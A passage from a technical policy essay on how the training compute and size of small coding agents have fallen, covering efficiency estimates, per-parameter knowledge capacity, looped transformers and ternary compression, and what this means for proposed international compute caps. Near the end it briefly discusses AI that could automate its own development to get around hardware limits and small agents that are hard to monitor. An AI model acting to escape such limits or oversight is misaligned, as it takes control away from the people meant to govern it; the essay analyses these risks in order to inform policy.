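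MIRI's overall estimate was that the training compute needed for a given capability falls 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the author predicted that some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ by September 2026. The critic predicted 3 × 10²³, a thirteenfold fall, so the two disagreed less than their argument suggests. Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests behind the index, which makes the prediction hard to check against current scores.

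Xiao and colleagues' "densing law" holds that the number of parameters a reference family would need to match a model's performance, divided by the model's actual number, doubles roughly every three and a half months. Coding agents at the 40% and 60% lines halved in size about every five months, a slower but similar rate. Both rates describe parameter counts and don't measure how fast training compute fell.

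### Savings that grow with scale

These estimates mostly assume that progress reduces the compute needed for every training run by the same factor. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training old and new designs at several scales. According to Epoch AI's description of the results, a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the advantage would exceed 20,000 times, or a gain of about 2.2 times a year over the period.

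That requires a bold extrapolation across another five powers of ten, because the largest experiments used 10¹⁸ FLOP. If the pattern holds, however, new methods save less in small training runs than in large ones, so agents trained with little compute would not see the savings measured at the frontier.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the switch from LSTMs to transformers and to the better balance of parameters and tokens that DeepMind found in 2022. Both changes came before SWE-Llama, so they can't explain why agents improved so much afterwards. The smallest agents also lose part of the second gain because they are trained on hundreds of times more tokens per parameter than DeepMind's rule recommends. Better data, distillation and agent training are more likely explanations for the improvement since 2023.

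Estimates for individual models don't include the compute used to develop and test new methods. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers at the University of Chicago report that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. The totals for Nanbeige4.2-3B also exclude the lab's trials with different numbers of passes.

### Why the estimates disagree, and what they mean for agents

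| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability across 38 benchmarks, without distilled models | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Cheapest models to reach a given index score, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200, around an overall view of 20 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Model designs and training methods, extended to 10²³ FLOP | 2.2 times | Not given |

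Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from measuring different things. The lower estimates focus on pre-training or model design, while MIRI also counts later training and distillation. Catching up with a known result is easier than reaching it first, because a follower can use the leader's outputs and knows the goal is possible. MIRI's index also gives a lot of weight to recent benchmarks and tool use, which hardly any 2023 models were trained for, so old models look weak and the later savings look large.

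Too little data is the other main cause. Few companies publish their training compute, and Ho and colleagues had to estimate the effect of compute from just twelve Llama models. In its newsletter, Epoch AI gives a best guess that the compute needed falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, after allowing for all stages of training. That is a reasonable summary, but the interval is very wide. After three years, the compute needed would be an eighth of its former level if it fell by a factor of 2 a year, but less than a hundred-thousandth if it fell by a factor of 50.

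None of these estimates is based on agent tasks alone. Ho and colleagues include SWE-bench Verified among their 38 benchmarks, but their single capability score fits it poorly, predicting too high a result for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a result for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Coding skill evidently depends on what a developer trains for as well as on general capability, so the average rate for all benchmarks may not apply to software repair.

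Agent training makes that problem worse. Mini-coder-4b almost certainly started at 4.0% and reached 26.8% with about 10²⁰ FLOP of agent training. An analyst who had only the first score would conclude that a model trained with 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP was far below 20%. Some models from 2023 and 2024 may likewise have been capable of better agent performance than anyone trained them to reach. Part of the measured fall in compute would then reflect the arrival of good agent data, which could improve old base models as well as new ones. The gain from first having such data happens only once, though better data and teachers can still add to it.

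Among these agents, training compute fell by a factor of roughly 3.5 a year from GPT-4 to mini-coder-4b, or about 11 a year if measured from Lingma. Both rates lie within the range of the wider estimates. But after August 2025 there was no clear fall in the compute needed to reach 60%. Qwen3-Coder-Next took about as much compute as gpt-oss-20b and scored higher, while Nanbeige4.2-3B took about three times as much. These figures could be off by up to a factor of three in either direction, so a modest fall could have gone undetected, but a twentyfold fall in a year should have been visible if anyone had tried to achieve it.

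Probably nobody tried to train a working agent with as little compute as possible. The Nanbeige lab wanted a model that fits on a personal computer, and the Qwen Team wanted one that runs fast, so neither had much reason to stop training early. A direct test would be to train a mixture-of-experts model from scratch with 10²² FLOP and then train it on the best agent data available. None of the agents in the table were made this way.

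## What could set a lower limit on size

A model with too few parameters may fail as an agent however long its developers train it. Storage is the clearest reason to expect a limit, since experiments have found that a model can hold about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A small model may also have too few layers for hard reasoning steps, and it may gain less from each additional trillion tokens of training text. Developers can partly work around these obstacles, but several of the methods reduce the number of parameters needed by using more computation.

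### How many facts a parameter can hold

Knowledge is hard to count in real text, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on only invented biographies. These described up to 20 million imaginary people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Because the facts were drawn at random, the researchers could calculate how much information each one carries. Picking one city out of 200 takes log₂(200), or 7.6 bits, and picking one university out of 300 takes 8.2. Each person's facts total about 47 bits, not counting the name. The place of work adds nothing because it follows from the employer. A model that gets 4 million people right must therefore hold nearly 190 million bits. If it has 95 million parameters, its capacity is about 2 bits per parameter.

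Allen-Zhu and Li also found a capacity of 2 bits per parameter across models of many sizes and designs, provided that training presented each fact about 1,000 times. With only 100 presentations, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Mixture-of-experts models lost little capacity. One with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters for each token, yet a dense model stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter. The number of facts Inkling 2 Mini can store should therefore depend mostly on its 26.4 billion total parameters, and much less on the 3.4 billion active ones.

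A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter, which by the researchers' estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. Nanbeige4.2-3B, with 4 billion parameters, could hold 8 billion bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a higher estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter. It also cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise everything in Wikidata, a public database that contains a larger body of facts.

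Ordinary training wastes much of this room. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk and showed the model each useful fact 100 times, it stored 20 times less useful knowledge than it did without the junk. Putting the equivalent of a website's name at the start of every useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2, because the model learned which sources to prioritize. So a developer can make room in a small model by cleaning or labelling the data, and a model that seems too small for its job may just have stored too much junk.

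A comparison of two released models also suggests that knowledge declines first as size falls. The Decoder's *thinking machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* compares Inkling Small, which has 276 billion parameters, with the original Inkling, which has more than three times as many. Inkling Small scored one point lower on Artificial Analysis's index and higher on several reasoning and coding tests, but it scored lower on factual knowledge and agent tasks. The two models may differ in training as well as size, so this is only weak evidence that the missing knowledge caused the lower agent scores.

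### Facts an agent can look up

An agent doesn't need to remember everything, because it can search. To repair the `kernS` bug in SymPy, it can look up the library's code, but it needs to know Python, what an unassigned variable is, how to write a search command, and roughly what a sensible repair looks like. These things appear far more than 1,000 times in training text, so a model can store them efficiently. Rare facts take up the most space for the least use, so they are the best ones to leave to search.

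But an agent has to know enough to start a search. Suppose a user reports that another website can submit a form on their behalf. A programmer who knows the term "cross-site request forgery" will search for the framework's built-in protection and switch it on. One who doesn't know the concept may write a poor substitute without suspecting there was anything to look up. An agent also needs enough background to recognise a wrong or outdated answer. It therefore can't easily do without a broad outline of what exists and what it is called, though the details can be left outside the model.

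Mini-coder-1.7b provides a rough estimate of how much storage that outline needs. At 2 bits per parameter, its 1.7 billion parameters can hold about 3.4 billion bits, or 425 megabytes. It solved half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified at least once in a hundred attempts at each, so the knowledge needed for those repairs apparently fits in that space along with everything else the model has stored. Work in an unfamiliar field might need much more background than fixing Python libraries.

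Looking things up also uses up turns, and the results fill the model's context. A small model that has to check the documentation for every function may run out of context or turns on a job that a larger model could do from memory.

### Running the same layers twice or more

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer takes the numbers that represent the text so far, updates them and passes them up, and the last layer's output gives the next token. A calculation whose steps depend on one another may need more layers than a small model has. The usual remedy is to add layers, but each new one brings its own parameters. A looped transformer reuses the layers it has, and Raschka counts the resulting depth like this:

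layers applied = layers before the loop + (layers in the loop × passes) + layers after the loop

Nanbeige4.2-3B loops through its whole stack of layers. A token's numbers pass through layers 1 to 22 in order, then through all 22 again before the model predicts anything, which gives a depth of 44 layers. Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers and repeats only the middle half. It runs layers 1 to 6 once, layers 7 to 18 three times and layers 19 to 24 once, which gives a depth of 6 + (12 × 3) + 6, or 48 layers.

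Running the same layers several times can be more useful than having more separate layers. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced the looped Ouro models, tested this on nested arithmetic. The model reads an expression such as (a × b) + c, with up to 24 operations in the hardest version, and must give the remainder after division by 23 without writing any intermediate steps. A model with twelve separate layers got 34.8% of the hardest expressions right. Three layers run four times, which takes the same amount of computation, got 92.2%. Three layers run only once got 11.0%. *CHASE* (2026) reports a similar result for Mamba, a different kind of network, in which four layers run six times beat 24 separate layers.

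Looping helps a model combine the facts it has stored, but it doesn't increase how much the model can store. The Ouro researchers repeated the biography experiment with models of 1 to 40 million parameters, and both the looped and ordinary models stored about 2 bits per parameter.

The arithmetic task suits looping very well because there is almost nothing to memorise. For ordinary language, the best comparison comes from Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, who trained a looped model and two ordinary ones on the same 310 billion tokens:

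| | Ordinary, 1.4 billion parameters | Looped four times, 1.4 billion | Ordinary, 3.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 69.1% | 83.3% | 82.8% |
| DROP (questions about a given passage) | 38.6% | 60.6% | 58.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge and reasoning) | 17.5% | 24.5% | 28.2% |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 57.3% | 59.3% | 67.9% |
| Training compute, relative to the first model | 1 | 4 | about 2.9 |

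The looped model matches a model almost three times its size on mathematics and reading but trails it on knowledge and common sense. The reading result matters for agents because DROP, the reading test, supplies the facts in the prompt, much as a search does. A small model with enough depth could use facts it is given about as well as the larger one, even though it stores fewer. The looped model took 1.4 times as much compute to train as the larger model.

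None of these are agent tasks. clauday's *LoopCoder-v2*, a blog summary of a research paper, gives the most direct figures for agents. It reports that a 7-billion-parameter coding model went from 43.0% to 64.4% on SWE-bench Verified when it ran its shared layers twice, and did worse with three or more passes. A 21-point gain would be remarkable, but the summary is second-hand, and attributing the gain to the loop would require a comparison with a single-pass model trained on the same data with the same compute.

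### Little gain from further passes

According to *Nanbeige 4.2-3B*, two passes through the loop kept about 75% of an ordinary transformer's token efficiency, presumably how much the model learns from each training token. More passes helped only marginally and made training less stable and much slower. The lab also found that adding the loop to a model it had already trained worked much less well than training with the loop from the start.

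Other teams stopped at three or four passes for similar reasons. When Marchenko and colleagues trained a model with eight passes, the last four barely changed its prediction error. The 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro base model scored 41.2% on the knowledge test MMLU after one pass, 60.4% after two, 66.7% after three and 67.5% after four. Its score fell when it ran more passes than it had used in training.

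The useful number of passes seems to depend on the task. Thinking Machines Lab built a research version of Inkling 2 Mini with an adjustable loop and tested it without written reasoning. According to *20 ГБ и ноутбук*, going from one pass to three raised the model's time horizon from 16 to 37 seconds, presumably the time a person would need for the hardest problems it could solve. On a test of consecutive logical operations, the model kept improving up to ten passes, though it was trained with at most five.

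An agent can also get more depth in a simpler way, by writing down intermediate results. The model runs through all its layers again for each new token and can use the earlier results, so even a shallow model can work through a long calculation one line at a time. Loops and written steps can partly replace each other. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) cites research showing that a model with m loops can simulate m steps of written reasoning. Having too few layers is therefore more likely to make a small agent slow than to make it fail, at least on problems it can break into steps.

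### The costs that looping leaves in place

Looping reduces the number of parameters a model has to store. With 44 separate layers of the same width, Nanbeige4.2-3B would need about 6 billion non-embedding parameters instead of 3 billion, but would use about the same computation per token. Inkling 2 Mini has 3.4 billion active parameters, or 5.4 billion if each is counted every time it is used. Its loop doubles the depth but raises the arithmetic per token by only about 60%, because half the layers and the vocabulary tables don't repeat.

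Attention memory grows too, because a looped model usually stores a separate set of intermediate results for each pass. Raschka calculates 1.5 mebibytes per token for the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro model, which runs 48 layers four times. A coding session of 32,000 tokens would need about 50 gigabytes of attention memory, ten times what the parameters take up at 16 bits.

The Ouro researchers found that the model could keep only the last pass's results while writing, with almost no loss of accuracy on GSM8K and a 2-point loss on a harder mathematics test. Sharing results between passes while the model read its prompt lowered GSM8K accuracy by more than 10 points. This limits the memory saved for an agent, which keeps reading new files and test output as it works. The Nanbeige lab halved the memory for stored results by sharing them between its model's two passes, but kept separate sets because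 they performed better. Looping had also added to the memory problems Halloran met with long prompts, so a looped model needs a computer with more memory than its small download size suggests.

### More text for the same small model

Developers have mostly made small models better by training them on more text. DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments suggest why this should pay less and less. They fitted the model's prediction error with a formula of this form:

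error = E + A ÷ parametersᵃ + B ÷ tokensᵇ

E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, and A, B, a and b are constants estimated from many training runs. More text shrinks the last term but not the parameter term, so a small model's error levels off above a large one's. With DeepMind's estimate of about 0.28 for b, each tenfold increase in text cuts the last term roughly in half. The formula is a rough guide here because DeepMind fitted it to models trained on far less text per parameter than today's small agents.

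The biography experiments show the same flattening for facts. Presenting each fact 1,000 times instead of 100 only doubled what a model could store. Allen-Zhu and Li add that further training may not raise capacity at all. Nanbeige4.2-3B trained on about 3,500 tokens for every bit it could hold at 2 bits per parameter. It can't keep most of what is in those tokens, so more text must help by improving which information it keeps or by teaching skills that take up little room.

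Two looped models with 1.4 billion parameters and similar designs suggest that training on more text improves scores, but slowly. Marchenko and colleagues' model was trained on 310 billion tokens and scored 56.8% on MMLU. ByteDance's Ouro was trained on 7.7 trillion, about 25 times as many, and scored 67.5%, or 10.7 points higher. Each team ran its own tests and chose its own data, so the amount of text alone may not account for the difference.

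Nanbeige's two base models show that models of a given size can keep improving well after this kind of reasoning would suggest they were near their limit. Both have 3 billion non-embedding parameters. The earlier one was trained on more than 7,000 tokens per parameter and scored 24.8% on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge and reasoning. The newer one, with a fifth more text, better data and the second pass, scored 35.2%. If looping adds no storage, the older model either had unused capacity or used its knowledge badly.

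A cleaner test would be to train versions of one small model on 10, 20 and 40 trillion tokens of equally good text, then give each the same agent training. A plateau in general prediction error would not show that agent performance had also plateaued, because an agent's score can jump when the agent makes slightly fewer mistakes per step.

### Fewer bytes, the same number of parameters

Parameter count may also be the wrong measure of size. In November 2026 the American company PrismML released Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B, which compresses Qwen3.8-27B from 53.8 gigabytes to 5.9. PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* calls it by far the strongest model for agent work at that memory size. The *Ternary-Bonsai-2.5-27B-GGUF* download page still lists it at 27 billion parameters, so it would not appear in a record of small models.

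The compression limits each parameter to −1, 0 or 1. Each group of 128 parameters shares a 16-bit scaling factor that restores the right overall magnitude. Storing one of three values takes at least 1.58 bits, and the scaling factor adds 0.125 bits per parameter. In practice the total is 1.76 bits per parameter, compared with 16 in the original.

KIberblick's *Bonsai 2.5 bringt Coding-Agenten auf den Laptop* (2026) lists PrismML's own scores for the uncompressed model and two compressed versions, the first from September:

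| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, uncompressed | 80.6% | 70.8% | 30.1% |
| Bonsai 2 (September) | 60.8% | 52.8% | 0% |
| Bonsai 2.5 (November) | 75.6% | 60.1% | 27.0% |

PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* claimed that the September version kept, on average, 98.2% of the original's benchmark performance. The loss was much larger on agent work, where the model kept only three quarters of the original's SWE-bench Verified score and solved nothing on DeepSWE. According to IT之家's *约 1/9 体积保留 93.7% 编程能力*, PrismML attributes this to small errors that build up over a long task until the agent loses sight of its goal or repeats a failed action. Such errors have little time to build up in short exam questions, which are therefore a poor test of a compressed agent.

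The November version has the same base model, format and file size. PrismML changed only the later training, teaching the model to use tool results better and to recover from failed steps, and regained 15 of the 20 points lost on SWE-bench Verified. Most of that loss therefore did not come from having too few bits. The score on AppWorld, a test of tool use, rose from 51.2 to 90.5. KIberblick reported that early user tests were mixed. PrismML's 30.1% for the uncompressed model on DeepSWE is also well below the 42.2% reported elsewhere, so its scores are safer to compare with one another than with other models' scores.

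Nanbeige4.2-3B is the smallest agent by parameter count, but Bonsai 2.5 is smaller in bytes. Nanbeige4.2-3B takes up about 8 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Bonsai 2.5 takes up less, even though it has nearly seven times as many parameters, and it has a higher reported score on SWE-bench Verified. Storing Nanbeige4.2-3B at 4 bits per parameter would reduce it to about 2 gigabytes, but the effect on its agent scores would need testing, because a model that uses more of its capacity may lose more performance at lower precision.

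A model's size in bytes has a firmer lower limit than its parameter count, because a file can't hold more information than it has bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model filled with facts would hold about 6.7 gigabytes of them, which can't fit in a 5.9-gigabyte file. Allen-Zhu and Li found that their models lost no knowledge when compressed to 8 bits per parameter, but that compressing them to 4 bits cut their capacity to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. The 4-bit result comes from one compression method, but it suggests that heavy compression may remove rare facts from a model even when its coding scores recover.

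### Fewer parameters can mean more training compute

A limit on parameters would not imply a limit on training compute. The biography experiments show that the smallest model able to hold a set of facts can take more compute to train than a larger one. A developer can store the same facts in a model at 2 bits per parameter, with 1,000 presentations of each fact, or in a model twice as large at 1 bit per parameter, with 100 presentations. Since training compute grows with parameters multiplied by tokens, the larger model needs 2 × 1/10, or a fifth, of the compute.

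Marchenko and colleagues' looped model also had almost two thirds fewer parameters than the model it matched at mathematics, but it took more compute to train. Bonsai 2.5 needs nine tenths less memory than Qwen3.8-27B but saves no training compute, since Alibaba had to train Qwen3.8-27B first. Better data could still cut the compute needed to train an agent of around 4 billion parameters, even if agents stop shrinking at that size. Loops, compression and longer training could also keep making agents smaller for a while if the compute needed stops falling.

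## What a falling size means for caps on training compute

A compute cap limits the operations used to train a model, so smaller agents weaken it only if they also take less compute to train. The strictest detailed proposal, a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, would already be too loose to prevent agents that can repair software. Training gpt-oss-20b took about a third of that compute, and the model scored above 60% on SWE-bench Verified. But supporters of caps mostly want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking.

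### Two proposals for a hard limit

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for MIRI under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The idea of a worldwide limit is older, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already offered a draft moratorium. The MIRI draft has these limits:

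| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, on a model that has already finished pre-training | Banned |
| Above 10²² FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site; approved techniques only |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

The 10²³ FLOP limit is mainly for models that predate the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They accept that nobody can stop people from using those with public weights, but think a coalition could prevent large changes to them.

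To enforce the limits, governments would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at full speed would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP. At a more typical 40% of full speed, they would need 18 days, and a run as large as gpt-oss-20b's would take about a year and a half. A patient group could therefore complete a run that size on hardware too small for inspectors to track, although doing so without approval would break the treaty.

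The ban would start slightly below the training compute of the best models of August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of such an agreement, and Scher and colleagues call the draft's numbers guesses that need more study.

Anthony Aguirre proposes a cap a thousand times higher in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would limit the total compute behind any output of an AI model to 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any developer had used when he wrote. He would also limit a model's running speed to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A 4-billion-parameter agent writing 100 tokens a second uses roughly 10¹² FLOP per second, a hundred-millionth of that limit.

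Aguirre concedes that a compute cap would have to be quite low to prevent dangerous human-level AI, so he adds strict legal liability for systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous. He expects a large industry of smaller "tool" models to continue under the caps. Developers could avoid the strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it uses little compute. This exemption is a weak point because a coding agent is autonomous by design, yet the less compute it takes to train, the more easily its developer could claim the exemption.

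The proposals also count compute differently. The MIRI draft counts the operations that adjust a model's own parameters, so a student's total leaves out its teacher's. Aguirre would count all the compute that contributed to a model, including the compute behind training data that another AI produced, and would stop counting only where a person had made a significant change. Under that rule, mini-coder-4b's total would include its teacher's compute, and distillation would no longer be a way to stay under the cap. But the rule would be hard to apply when a lab doesn't name its teachers, as with Nanbeige4.2-3B, or when the teacher's training compute is unknown, as with Fara1.5.

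### Thresholds that only trigger duties

Existing law requires less of developers than a cap would. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that the EU AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents, but may still train and sell it. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

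Every coding agent in the earlier compute estimates took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but a low total doesn't guarantee exemption. The law firm Fenwick, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, considers a developer who trains a large teacher and distils it into a student below the threshold. The student may not be exempt, because the Act also allows regulators to classify a model by benchmarks and other technical evidence.

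A separate rule covers people who modify someone else's model. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, they normally become the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning takes around 1% of pre-training compute in most cases. Apart from one small robotics model, the largest share they knew of was about 14%. Agent training for Fara1.5-9B took roughly 0.5%. Nearly everyone who turns a published model into an agent will therefore stay below the threshold, however much the training improves the model.

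### The argument against a fixed cap

The case against caps from falling compute has four steps:

1. A working agent needs some minimum amount of training compute.
2. That minimum falls over time.
3. A cap that stays where it is will therefore end up above the minimum.
4. From then on, the cap no longer blocks working agents.

Training a working agent must take some minimum amount of compute, but that minimum is hundreds or thousands of times lower for a developer who starts from a published base model than for one who trains from scratch. A cap that counts each training run separately has to account for the lower figure, because the base models are already public.

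There is good evidence that the minimum fell up to 2025, but only weak evidence that it has fallen since. For example, the compute needed to score 60% on SWE-bench Verified has not clearly fallen since August 2025. For AI in general, estimates of the yearly fall range from threefold to sixteenfold or more. All these figures cover years when companies kept training larger models and publishing their methods, and a cap would change both.

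The minimum compute may fall steadily without ever dropping below the cap. If the compute needed for some ability levelled off at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a cap at 10²⁴ would keep developers from reaching that ability indefinitely. But for software repair, the minimum is already below 10²⁴. The table applies the MIRI draft to several agents, using the earlier estimates. It treats each base model as a new training run and the agent training as a change to an existing model.

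| Agent | Training the base (FLOP) | Rule for a new base | Agent training (FLOP) | Rule for agent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 × 10²³ | Needs approval | Not published | Unknown |
| mini-coder-4b | 8.6 × 10²³ | Needs approval | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | No oversight |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 10²⁴ | At the edge of the ban | Not published | Unknown |
| Fara1.5-9B | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | Banned | 10²² | At the edge of monitoring |
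| SERA-32B, $2,000 version | 7 × 10²⁴ | Banned | 1.4 × 10²¹ | No oversight |

The last step of the argument holds for the cap alone, but the MIRI draft has other controls. Each base model in the table was trained with at least 30 times the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring begins, so inspectors would know about any new model of that size and could refuse to allow it. They could also halt a training run if the model showed worrying abilities. They would have much less control over agent training. Most of the known agent training runs are too small to need approval, and the developers of SERA and Fara1.5 could start from existing base models that the treaty would no longer let anyone train.

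The argument is also weaker for harder work, such as building large software features or doing desktop jobs with hundreds of steps. The minimum compute needed for such work could stay above the cap for years.

### A worked example

Suppose that an ability needs 10²⁵ FLOP today and that the amount needed falls by the same factor every year. The time until the ability fits under a cap is:

years = log(compute needed today ÷ cap) ÷ log(yearly factor)

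| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until the ability fits under 10²⁴ FLOP | Years until it fits under 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 16 times | 0.8 | 2.5 |

After the shorter time, developers could legally train a model with this ability if they got approval, and after the longer time they could do so without telling anyone. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues set the ban below DeepSeek-V3's compute, partly as a buffer against better methods. That buffer lasts one year if the yearly fall is threefold, and less than five months if it is sixteenfold.

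A higher cap changes only which abilities start above it. An ability that needs 10²⁸ FLOP, ten times Aguirre's 10²⁷ cap, would fall under that cap in the same 0.8 to 2.1 years.

The example assumes that someone has already built a model with the ability, which makes it easier for others to build one. If the cap prevented that first model, progress towards the ability could be much slower than any of these rates.

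Scher and colleagues compare their limits to the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The comparison leaves out that training compute is only a proxy for ability, and that 10²⁴ FLOP produces a more capable model each year. A bomb's yield directly measures its destructive power, so a 150-kiloton limit allows the same destructive power every year.

### Two effects of cheaper training

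Cheaper training helps the leading developers as well as those trying to catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate these results. The access effect means that a given performance takes less money over time, so more developers can reach it. In 2017, for example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000, and in 2021 it cost $5. The performance effect means that a given sum buys better performance over time, so the biggest spenders can stay ahead. Their model has two steps:

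operations = H(money)

performance = A(operations)

Without a cap, leading developers gain from both cheaper chips and better training methods. A cap limits how many operations anyone may use to train a model, so cheaper chips no longer raise the best performance the law allows, but better methods still do. Cheaper chips also let more developers afford a training run at the cap. At the prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million, so one at 10²⁴ would have cost about $700,000.

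Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to be the first to discover most dangerous abilities. Before those abilities spread, they could use their stronger models for defence, for instance to find software flaws before attackers do. A cap would weaken this defence by stopping large developers from training larger models to stay ahead. They could still use models trained before the cap and run many copies at once. In some fields, such as biotechnology, even a much better model may not be enough to defend against a weaker one.

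They also predict that followers will catch up wherever better performance stops being useful. That fits the coding results, in which small models have caught up on SWE-bench Verified but not on the harder DeepSWE.

Pilz and colleagues argue that a coordinated pause would probably work only while few developers could reach the dangerous ability. More developers could reach it the longer the pause lasted, because of the access effect, and they doubt that even strict oversight of compute could fully control the spread.

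### Lowering the cap

One reply to the argument is that a cap need not stay fixed. The MIRI draft would set up a technical body that could propose new limits. The body's director could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

If the compute needed for an ability fell threefold a year, the cap would have to drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in about four years to keep blocking it. If it fell sixteenfold a year, the cap would have to drop that far in less than two years. At 10²² FLOP, the ban would cover runs that 16 H100s can finish in about a week. The limit on unmonitored clusters would also have to shrink from 16 H100s to one within one to two and a half years.

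Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They don't know whether anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. Aguirre cites a 2.5-fold yearly fall in the compute needed for image recognition and concedes that a compute limit wouldn't stay useful for very long if the most capable systems improved at that rate.

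Lowering the cap can therefore add a few years of delay, but it does not affect models that were trained under the previous cap and have already been published.

### Restricting research on efficiency

Scher and colleagues would restrict research too, because lower caps would not be enough. Their draft covers research on methods that greatly reduce the compute a general-purpose model needs, ways to spread training over many small sites, and better AI chips. They worry about sudden advances as well as the steady trend, and cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress.

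Such a ban would affect some kinds of progress more than others. Large advances in model design have often taken a lot of compute to develop, so inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing the work. The recent gains in small agents came from research that needed less compute, such as the SERA training method and Dettmers's harness repairs.

It is also unclear how much of this work the draft would cover. Its definition of AI methods includes selecting and generating data but excludes anything that doesn't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. But the notes mention advances in how people run models, so a better harness might count. The draft also exempts research on specific applications unless it advances general ability, and a developer could argue that software repair is a specific application.

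Enforcement would depend on tracking people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced models. Inspectors could plausibly interview a group of that size. But millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and Scher and colleagues admit that a project by a few researchers using common hardware would be hard to detect.

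Published methods would also remain available, and developers may be able to get further savings from them without new research. A research ban would probably slow the fall in required training compute rather than stop it, but that would still be useful. If the ban cut the yearly reduction from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, an ability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 5.7 years to fall under a 10²⁴ cap, instead of 2.1.

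### Bug-fixing agents and superintelligence

A cap doesn't have to block every agent. Scher and colleagues want people to keep using current AI, and they define superintelligence as a system able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An agent that repairs Django bugs is far less capable than that, so by this standard the cap has not failed just because a 4-billion-parameter model can fix software.

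The reply is a good one as far as present agents go. The evidence on small agents concerns abilities that larger models already had, so it neither shows nor rules out that someone could train a superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because, they say, nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous abilities.

Small agents could still matter to a cap on training compute. Pilz and colleagues list exploiting security flaws among the dangerous abilities that future models may have. This overlaps with repairing software, since both require finding faults in code. A cap meant to prevent such misuse would have to be much tighter than one meant only to prevent superintelligence.

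Coding agents might also help researchers find more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues warn that AI able to automate much of its own development could make up for limits on hardware. In August 2025 they did not think existing models were clearly capable of this. Bug-repair scores are weak evidence of this ability, because a benchmark bug comes with a description and a test, while a research problem often has neither. If small agents did become useful researchers, monitoring them would be difficult, since many of them run on a single personal computer.

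### Teachers that people already have

A cap would also stop developers from training larger teacher models. Small agents have depended heavily on such teachers, so without new ones, the compute needed for new abilities should fall more slowly. It would be especially hard to get small models to score higher than the last teachers trained before the cap.
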